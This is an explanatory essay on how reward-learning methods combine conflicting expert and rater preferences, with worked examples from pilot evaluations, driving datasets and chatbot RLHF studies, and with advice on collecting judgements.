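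Siththaranjan and colleagues saw the effects of pooling in real data from people who had compared chatbot answers. Raters picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
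|---|---|---|
| Helpful half | 52% | 73% |
| Harmless half | 4% | 50% |
| Both halves | 25% | 68% |

The pooled model fell between the other two on both tests. The raters in this dataset had different instructions but not necessarily different tastes, like a group of pilots in which half were told to attack the other jet and half to escort it.

### Strong feelings

The Borda count ignores how strongly the experts feel. Suppose we could measure how much each camp likes each pursuit:

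| | Majority (55%) | Minority (45%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | −5 | −1.70 |
| Middle | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Smooth | 0.8 | 1 | 0.89 |

The majority barely care which pursuit they get, but the minority think the fast one is terrible, perhaps because they consider it unsafe. On average, the middle pursuit is now the best and the fast one is by far the worst. But both groups rank the pursuits in the same order as before, so their comparisons still split 55 to 45 and the model still chooses the fast one.

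Even if the minority's dislike were less extreme, switching from the fast pursuit to the middle one could raise the average. Each majority expert loses 0.1 from the switch, so the average rises if each minority expert gains more than 0.55 × 0.1/0.45, or about 0.12. The minority therefore needs to feel only slightly more strongly than the majority.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank options by their average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also showed that standard preference learning ranks the options correctly if, roughly, individual opinions of each option vary around its average independently and in the same way for every option. Random error might meet this condition, but a lasting split over speed and smoothness does not, because an expert who dislikes the fast pursuit is also likely to prefer the smooth one.

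The average is not always the right target either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. An average also requires a common scale for the strength of everyone's preferences, which pilots' ratings may not provide.

The example assumes that experts always choose the pursuit they like more. If they sometimes make mistakes, but less often when they feel strongly, their votes partly reflect how strongly they feel. Suppose each expert chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with β = 1 and the utilities in the table. Majority experts would then pick the fast pursuit over the middle one only about 52% of the time, and minority experts almost never would. The fast pursuit would get 29% of the votes in that comparison, and the fitted model would rank the middle one first.

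Careful experts can therefore make the problem worse. The Halpern survey reports a 2025 result by Gölz and colleagues on the ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility of the option the model chooses. In the worst case, this ratio grows at least in proportion to how consistently the raters choose what they like. When each rater makes only one comparison, the worst case for every other method also grows in proportion to consistency, although the best methods can halve the rate. These worst-case results do not show how much a typical group of pilots would lose.

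Timing raters is another way to learn how strongly they feel. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard model from psychology in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then decides. People with stronger preferences reach the threshold sooner, and for experts who nearly always choose what they prefer, the decision time is inversely proportional to the strength of the preference. Between the fast and middle pursuits, the majority's preference has a strength of 0.1 and the minority's 5.9, so the majority would take 59 times as long to decide. Echenique and colleagues proved that one can recover the average preference from choices and response times together, even if every rater is anonymous and answers only once.

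Their main method assumes that all raters have the same threshold, so a cautious pilot who replays both recordings before answering would look nearly indifferent, even if the pilot strongly preferred one. The researchers tested the method on artificial data and on people's choices between rewards available at different times, so it is unclear how well it would work for twenty-second flight recordings.

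### A split that looks like carelessness

For any one pair, the Bradley-Terry model can match a split among experts by raising β, its setting for mistakes. If the fast pursuit scores 12 and the smooth one 10, a 55-45 split requires a β of about 10:

β = (12 − 10) / ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 10

Read literally, this describes experts who all prefer the fast pursuit but are so careless that they pick the wrong one 45% of the time. In the example, nobody is careless, and every expert would give the same answers next week. The votes on this pair fit both descriptions equally well, for the reasons Saravanan and colleagues give. Because the formula has only one set of scores, it can account for the minority's answers only as carelessness.

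The mistake matters because the usual remedy for careless raters is to collect more answers. That would bring the model closer to the experts' ranking if they shared one, but when they are split, it only increases the model's confidence that the fast pursuit should come first.

Keeping a record of who gave which answer does not help if the model still assumes a single ranking. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes several versions of the Bradley-Terry model that estimate each rater's reliability and give less weight to inconsistent raters. In one of them, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

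1 / (1 + exp(−γ(score of A − score of B)))

where γ is higher for more reliable raters. In the three-pursuit example, a minority expert contradicts the majority's ranking every time. If γ can't be negative, the value that best fits this expert is 0, which means the expert's answers have no effect on the scores. The model would discard 45% of the experts as unreliable and learn only from the other 55%, who agree about everything. If γ can be negative, the result is stranger still, because the model reverses the minority's answers and counts them as further support for the fast pursuit. Both versions measure consistency against the group's ranking, when what matters here is whether an expert agrees with their own earlier answers.

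Comparing all three pairs gives a hint that the Bradley-Terry model does not fit the votes. The model assumes that experts share one ranking and make fewer mistakes when the pursuits are further apart. A 55-45 split between neighbouring pursuits would therefore imply about 60-40 between the fast and smooth ones, but the experts in the example split 55-45 on that pair too. The difference is so small that an experimenter would need roughly 2,400 answers on each pair for an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting it would not prove that there were two camps, because raters who shared one ranking but made mistakes equally often on easy and hard pairs would produce the same votes.

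A reward tree at least makes it easier to find where the answers conflict. Bewley and colleagues traced their Chase tree's low reward for flying below 50 to 49 comparisons between flights that went below that height and flights that stayed in the neighbouring part of the tree. The artificial evaluator had preferred the higher flight in all 49. If pooled answers from real pilots had split 27 to 22, the tree would still have shown a single reward for that leaf, but an engineer could have found the conflict by looking up the comparisons behind it.

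## How should disagreeing experts' judgements be combined?

The best way to combine experts' judgements depends on why they disagree. Averaging works if they share an aim and make independent mistakes. If they want different things, engineers need a method that keeps their preferences separate, or somebody has to decide whose preferences the controller will follow. Researchers have recently tried such methods on cars, simulated robots and chatbots, though often with artificial raters instead of people.

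### Majority votes

The simplest method treats the majority's choice for each pair of recordings as the right answer. Suppose nine pilots each pick the better of two landings 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will then be right about 90% of the time. But if all nine make the same mistakes because they learned the same bad habit from one instructor, the majority will be right only 70% of the time. Averaging numerical ratings also assumes that mistakes are independent, and averaging Cooper-Harper ratings further assumes that the steps of the scale are equal.

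A majority vote also hides how close the vote was. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on the majority's choices between chatbot answers. Where the raters had agreed, one model gave the preferred answer an average probability of 0.79. Where most raters had called the pair a tie, it still gave one answer 0.66. Its predictions were about as decisive for pairs that split the raters as for pairs on which they agreed. Training on every individual vote made the predictions less decisive, but they still didn't distinguish the two kinds of pair. Given one pair of each kind, using the gap between the answers' scores to identify the split pair would have worked about 44% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

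### Weighting raters by reliability

Raters who make more mistakes should have less say, but their mistakes are hard to measure when nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for patient records. Their method usually starts with the majority's verdicts as its best guess at the right answers. It estimates each rater's error rates by comparing their answers with this guess, then improves the guess by giving more weight to raters with lower error rates. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stabilise.

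This assumes that every question has one true answer and that raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose ten pilots judge 100 recorded landing approaches, and two of the pilots are more cautious than the rest:

| Approaches | Eight pilots | Two cautious pilots |
|---|---|---|
| 60 good ones | Accept | Accept |
| 20 flown close to the minimum speed | Accept | Reject |
| 20 bad ones | Reject | Reject |

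Every pilot also presses the wrong button 5% of the time. The method treats the majority's verdicts as correct, so it counts 80 approaches as acceptable. The cautious pilots reject about 22 of those 80, which gives them an error rate of 27.5% on acceptable approaches, compared with 5% for the others.

Now suppose only three pilots judge a new, slow approach. Both cautious pilots reject it and one of the others accepts it. A majority vote would reject it. The weighted method multiplies the odds that an approach is acceptable (80 to 20) by a factor for each pilot's answer:

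(80/20) × (0.95/0.05) × (0.275/0.95)² ≈ 6.4

Odds of 6.4 to 1 are a probability of about 86%, so the method accepts the approach. It gives one pilot's judgement more weight than the other two pilots' combined, because those two had disagreed with the majority before.

That would be the right result if the cautious pilots had misperceived the approaches, for example because their replay screen showed speeds ten knots too low. Fixing the screen and asking them again would be even better, because the panel would then have usable judgements from ten pilots instead of eight.

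The result would be wrong if the two pilots saw the correct speed and wanted a wider margin in case of a gust. They might still lose a fair vote of all ten pilots, but the method records their preference as a defect and gives their later votes less weight as a result. The two may even have noticed a danger that the other eight missed, just as single pairs of airline pilots spotted mistakes in the low-fuel video that the other pairs overlooked.

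Each pilot's answer would be the same in all these cases, so no formula that uses only the answers can tell the cases apart. An engineer could tell them apart by showing the pilots the measured speed and asking for the reasons behind their answers.

### Reversing a rater's answers

Some methods go further and reverse the answers of raters who consistently oppose the rest. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) learn a single set of scores together with a trust value for each rater. The trust value works like γ in the earlier formula, so a negative value reverses the rater's answers.

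The answers alone cannot show which raters deserve trust, because reversing all the scores and all the trust values leaves every prediction unchanged. The researchers therefore start with equal trust in every rater and all scores at zero. This makes the first update roughly an equal vote, so the larger group determines the direction of the ranking. They call this "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee". They tested all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, random and opposed experts in a simulated group of ten. The method learned the right ranking about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered opposed ones. When opposed experts were in the majority, it learned the ranking backwards.

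Hosseini and colleagues also trained simulated robots on tasks such as opening a door. When one of four artificial raters systematically opposed the true goal, their method produced good controllers, while giving all raters equal weight failed. But real pilots don't systematically prefer bad flying, and the two cautious pilots' influence would depend on which recordings the engineers chose. If most comparisons set a slow approach against a slightly faster one, these two pilots would oppose the other eight nearly every time. Their trust values would turn negative, and each of their votes for a wider margin would count as a vote for a narrower one. If the comparisons also included many plainly bad approaches, the same two pilots would mostly agree with the others and keep some positive trust.

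### Weighting by field of expertise

A rater's weight can also depend on the question. An engineer's answer might count for more on structural loads, and a pilot's on workload. Hosseini and colleagues describe three methods of this kind. Daniels and colleagues let a rater's expertise vary with the situation, but they used artificial raters whose expertise they had set themselves. Barnett and colleagues assume that each rater's reliability is already known and use it to decide whom to ask. Czempin and colleagues learn expertise along with the reward, but someone must first decide which answers to trust, because they use a trusted set to choose between versions of the model.

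Weighting by expertise makes sense when training helps a rater find the answer. A structural engineer should have more say on whether a landing would damage the undercarriage. It makes less sense for a question such as how much comfort to give up for precision. A test pilot may be unusually good at feeling a delay in the controls, but that doesn't mean the sharp response the pilot prefers is right for airliner passengers.

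### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model gives each option a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, each option has an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. Engineers can look for options with a large σ and find out why they divide people. They can also train the controller on a low point in each option's range, so that it avoids anything some raters strongly dislike.

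The researchers tested this caution on the pooled chatbot data, where a standard reward model had scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of trick prompts. They also tested a distributional model, which gave a probability to each of several fixed scores. It rated the harmful answer higher on 32.1% of the prompts when they used its average score, and on 13.4% when they used the lowest 1% of its range. The benefit therefore came from using the cautious score, since the average did worse than the standard model. The distributional model's agreement with raters about helpfulness was 66.2%, two percentage points below the standard model's.

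Zhang and colleagues tested how well such models detect real disagreements between people. The table shows how often each model, given one pair that people disagreed on and one that they agreed on, would pick the one they disagreed on, in two collections of chatbot comparisons. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on majority choices | 46% | 48% |
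| Original distributional model | 55% | 57% |
| Improved distributional model | 62% | 58% |

The improved version also learns from ties and from whether a rater found the difference slight or significant. A further version predicts how many raters will give each score from 1 to 5. It reached 65% on the second collection, which is better than a single score can do, but the models would still miss or misjudge many disputes.

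These models normally assume that opinions of one option vary independently of opinions of another, which is unrealistic when pilots fall into two camps. In the earlier pursuit example, where the camps have opposite rankings, every pair splits 55 to 45. The model can fit these votes almost perfectly by giving the smooth pursuit a wide range of scores and the other two narrow ones, or equally well by giving only the fast pursuit a wide range. A cautious controller would avoid the smooth pursuit in the first case and the fast pursuit in the second, although the votes are the same. If the minority dislikes the fast pursuit because it is dangerous, the model could lead the controller to avoid the smooth pursuit instead.

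### Groups of raters and the worst-off group

If engineers know who gave each answer, they can learn a separate reward model for each group of like-minded raters. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) choose the number of groups and start with a reward model for each. They assign each rater to the model that best explains that rater's answers, retrain each model on its raters' answers, and repeat. They then train a single chatbot for everyone, adjusting it at each step to raise the score of the group it currently serves worst.

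Their experiments show why a small group may need this protection. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted one group's preferences 67% of the time and the other's 70% of the time. When one group was ten times larger, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 42%, worse than guessing. The next table shows how often chatbots trained in different ways beat the original chatbot, according to each group's preferences.

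| Training | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, ten-to-one data | 55% | 45% |
| Protecting the worst-off group | 58% | 60% |

(The max-min chatbot learned from groups of equal size, so part of its advantage may come from more balanced data. A single reward model trained on equal groups scored 56% and 52%.)

GPT-4 simulated the raters and also judged the results. The method sorted every simulated rater into the right group after four rounds, but GPT-4's instructions gave those raters clearly different preferences. Real pilots' preferences may vary gradually, and dividing a panel of eight could leave a group with only two members.

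Identifying the worst-off group also requires comparing scores between groups. In the earlier example of strong feelings, the lowest scores that either group gave the fast, middle and smooth pursuits were −5, 0.9 and 0.8, so the method selects the middle pursuit. This seems sensible, because nobody minds it much.

But scores learned from comparisons have no natural zero, so the engineers have to choose one, perhaps by giving a reference flight a score of zero in both groups. The majority slightly prefer the fast pursuit to the middle one, so if the fast pursuit is the reference, switching to the middle one lowers their score to −0.1, and the method keeps the fast one. If the smooth pursuit is the reference, the method keeps that one instead. It keeps whichever pursuit is the reference, because any change from it makes one of the groups worse off.

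Protecting the worst-off group would give the two cautious pilots a strong say over slow approaches. That is desirable if they value safety margins more than the others do, but they would have just as much influence if they disagreed because of a faulty replay screen.

Robotics researchers have also begun to use several reward models. *PrefMoE* (2026) learns several and mixes them, because people in a crowd give conflicting verdicts on the same pair of robot recordings and one person's verdicts can change over time. According to Hosseini and colleagues, the mixture depends on the recording, not on who judged it, so it could cope with conflicting answers without showing what any particular rater wants. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a method designed for one rater but also tried on robot comparisons from a crowd of real people.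 The researchers suspect that such a crowd has more than one centre of opinion and leave the problem to future work.

With a small panel, engineers could train one model for each expert and see where the models differ. *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025) reports a separate reward model for each annotator of a set of driving scenes, and a combined one. The results changed little once the models were trained on about 70% of the data. However, the annotators were ranking scenes, not judging how well someone drove, so a model of driving quality may need a different amount of data.

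### Asking which mission or user it is for

Engineers don't need a compromise between experts if they know whose preference applies. They can give the reward model the mission or the user as an extra input, so that the same flight can score well for an attack and badly for an escort. This works if the disagreement depends on something that engineers can record during training and know when the controller is in use.

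Most of the recent examples come from cars. In *STAGE* (2026), drivers adjust a single number until they like the resulting driving style, with higher values producing more aggressive driving. But a single control cannot satisfy a driver who wants both quick cornering and gentle braking. The researchers wrote rules to compare how aggressive different recordings were, instead of asking people to compare them.

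*StyleDrive* (2025) provides real-world data and a benchmark for cars that adapt to a stated preference. *Drive My Way* (2026) uses a driver's long-term preferences and short instructions. In one of its studies, people watched clips of the car driving under conservative, neutral and aggressive instructions and judged whether the driving matched each instruction. By their judgement, the *Drive My Way* method followed the instructions better than the *StyleDrive* method did. People can agree that a clip shows aggressive driving even if they disagree about whether they would want to ride in the car.

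In *Driving Like Yourself* (2026), fifty participants compared a model adapted to an individual driver with a standard one. They chose the adapted model 76% of the time on one route and 72% on another. On a measure of how closely the car matched a driver's style, the adapted model scored 0.706, compared with 0.680 for a model that learned the style from preference comparisons. The gap is modest, so the preference comparisons had already captured much of what could be learned about style.

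A rater's group may not be enough to predict what handling that rater wants. In the Stellantis simulator test, teammates wanted different handling, but a model based only on the drivers' region would have given them the same car. Tailoring handling to each user can also harm other people or be impractical. A passenger may enjoy aggressive driving that frightens a cyclist, and an airline can't give every first officer a different aircraft.

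### Ties and discarded pairs

Some disagreements disappear if raters can decline to choose. *DriveCritic* (2025) collected pairs of driving paths, some of which compared cautious human driving with faster progress, and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. *DriveJudge* (2026) removed more pairs from the same collection, including one in which the car crept forward on one path and stayed still on the other, and both were safe. *DriveJudge* argues that forcing a choice between equally reasonable paths adds noise.

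Researchers are right to discard ambiguous pairs if raters choose between the options at random. But a driver who always prefers to stay still, perhaps because a pedestrian might step out, has a real preference. Discarding every ambiguous pair may therefore remove the cases where experts care about different things. It would be safer to show raters a sample of these pairs again and discard only those on which individual raters contradict themselves.

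Even a genuine tie shows that two scores should be close. *TREND* (2025) uses a vision-language model to compare images of a robot's movements, and skips any pair for which the model has no preference. It could instead count each tie as half a vote for each movement. The improved model from Zhang and colleagues treats a tie as a difference of less than half a point.

Raters differ in how often they give ties. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts compared the beauty of images, and each expert's share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Those who gave more ties agreed less with the group's ranking. The researchers suggest that excessive ties hide real differences in quality, but some of these experts may have been more honest about close cases. Asking them to explain a few of their ties would help distinguish these two explanations.

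If the task was unclear, engineers should restate it and ask the experts again, because allowing ties is not enough. This takes more of the experts' time, so engineers should start with the pairs that most affect the controller's behaviour.

### Fixed safety limits

Another proposal is for engineers to set safety limits in advance, such as a minimum height, and use the experts' preferences only to choose among behaviours within those limits.

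Most scoring systems instead allow some trading between safety and other goals. Under the fast-jet study's formula, for example, a program could gain by flying too low if this kept it close enough to the ideal distance. Waymo's raters also use deductions. According to Xu and colleagues, each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. A path with one safety fault therefore scores 8, the same as a safe path with two minor faults, although raters can deduct more when several faults occur together. A fixed limit would exclude the unsafe path however efficient it was.

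One objection is that experts also disagree about the limits of acceptable handling. Some of the best evidence from driving comes from *CoLT-Drive* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which used an image generator to add obstacles, such as a dog, a pothole or a fallen tree, to photographs of roads. For each of 1,768 images, three reviewers independently listed every safe and acceptable combination of speed and steering. A driving model passes if its speed and steering match any combination on the final list.

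| Obstacle | Images on which the reviewers' lists differed |
|---|---|
| Road hazards, such as potholes and oil spills | 35.6% |
| People and animals | 20.7% |
| Solid objects, such as traffic cones | 18.7% |
| Harmless objects, such as plastic bags | 16.3% |
| Full blockages, such as fallen trees | 16.6% |
| All images | 21.5% |

These figures overstate the disagreement about safety, because one extra action on a reviewer's list counts as a difference. But the reviewers often disagreed about how strongly to react, whether to steer around an obstacle, and which direction was safe.

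Banning whatever any expert would ban avoids arguments about the limits, but it quickly becomes too strict as experts are added. If each of ten experts independently rejects 5% of safe behaviours by mistake, the rule will ban about 40% of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Allowing whatever any expert would allow could let through 40% of unsafe behaviours, if the experts wrongly accept those at the same rate. Tang and colleagues instead had their reviewers discuss every disputed action, taking into account the obstacle's position, the space available and the surrounding traffic. Discussion can expose a mistake that a vote would hide, though a senior expert may also persuade the others to change their minds.

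A better reply to the objection is that part of a safety limit is often a matter of fact. Engineers can measure the speed at which an aircraft stalls, so experts who disagree about it can check. How far above that speed the aircraft should stay depends on how likely gusts are and how much risk is tolerable. Somebody accountable, such as the operator or a regulator, can set that margin after hearing the experts' reasons. As with the landing limits in military helicopter standards, the experts may still disagree, but the decision is visible, so the two cautious pilots know what margin they are arguing against. A weight inside a learned reward model would be much harder for them to find and challenge.

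Engineers could also set a limit only where nearly all the experts agree, and let the experts' preferences decide the disputed cases. For example, all ten pilots might reject any approach below the minimum speed, while only two object to approaches just above it. The limit would not stop the other eight from outvoting the two cautious pilots on every disputed approach.

Fixed limits have practical problems too. A controller that learns to save time will tend to fly as close to the limit as it can, where a gust may push it over. The limit therefore needs a buffer, and experts may disagree about its size. In an emergency, it may also be impossible to meet every limit. Xu and colleagues point out that partly leaving the road may be reasonable when it avoids a crash, although other scoring systems penalise it heavily. Engineers would have to rank the limits in advance, for example by putting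 collision avoidance ahead of staying on the road.

Fixed limits still seem better for the most obvious dangers, which enough votes for comfort or speed could otherwise outweigh. When experts dispute a margin, the main advantage of a fixed limit is that somebody has to choose it openly.

### How to collect the judgements

Analysts can't later recover who gave an answer or why if nobody wrote it down. For example, engineers who want ten pilots to compare recordings from the pursuit task could proceed as follows.

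1. *State the task and its standards.* Tell the pilots whether the jet is attacking or escorting, what the weather is like and how close it must stay. Say whether they should judge by their own skill or on behalf of a less experienced pilot. Leave them to decide how to weigh speed against smoothness. Before they start, ask them to describe the task in their own words, so that misunderstandings come to light.

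2. *Record each pilot's identity and role.* A code is enough to protect the pilot's name, as long as all the answers from one person carry the same code. Note the pilot's training, current job and experience of similar aircraft. Without these records, engineers can't look for groups or check whether test pilots differ from operational ones.

3. *Allow answers other than A and B.* Offer "equally good" and "can't compare" as separate choices. Then ask whether each recording would be acceptable on its own, because a pilot may prefer one of two dangerous pursuits, or like both. Comparisons should still do most of the work. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, individual experts' rankings had correlations of 0.78 to 0.92 with the group's when they compared images, and 0.71 to 0.87 when they rated each image separately.

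4. *Repeat some comparisons.* If each pilot makes 200 comparisons, repeat 20 of them some days later without saying so, and swap the order of the recordings. Ten pilots would then provide 200 repeats. If they change 10% of their answers, the estimate for the whole panel should be within about two percentage points, though the estimate for a single pilot could easily be off by seven. This is enough to show how much of the panel's disagreement is random error, but not to rank the pilots by reliability.

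5. *Ask for written reasons before any discussion.* A sentence is enough, and engineers with little time can ask only about rejected recordings and a random sample of the rest. Chua and colleagues asked for a short reason with every verdict on a chatbot answer. They give the example of a question about when Malaysia became independent. The answer 1957 refers to the independence of Malaya, and 1963 to the formation of Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A vote would make one answer look wrong, but the reasons show that people were answering different questions. A pilot who writes "too rough for an escort" reveals the same kind of misunderstanding.

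The engineers should then check disputed facts against the flight data, correct any misunderstandings and repeat the affected comparisons. They should do this before applying the rule from Saravanan and colleagues for choosing between averaging, personalising and asking again. They should keep the original answers as well as the combined score, since a later team may have a good reason to combine the answers differently. At about a minute each, the comparisons would take each pilot roughly four hours, plus the time to write reasons and answer any follow-up questions.
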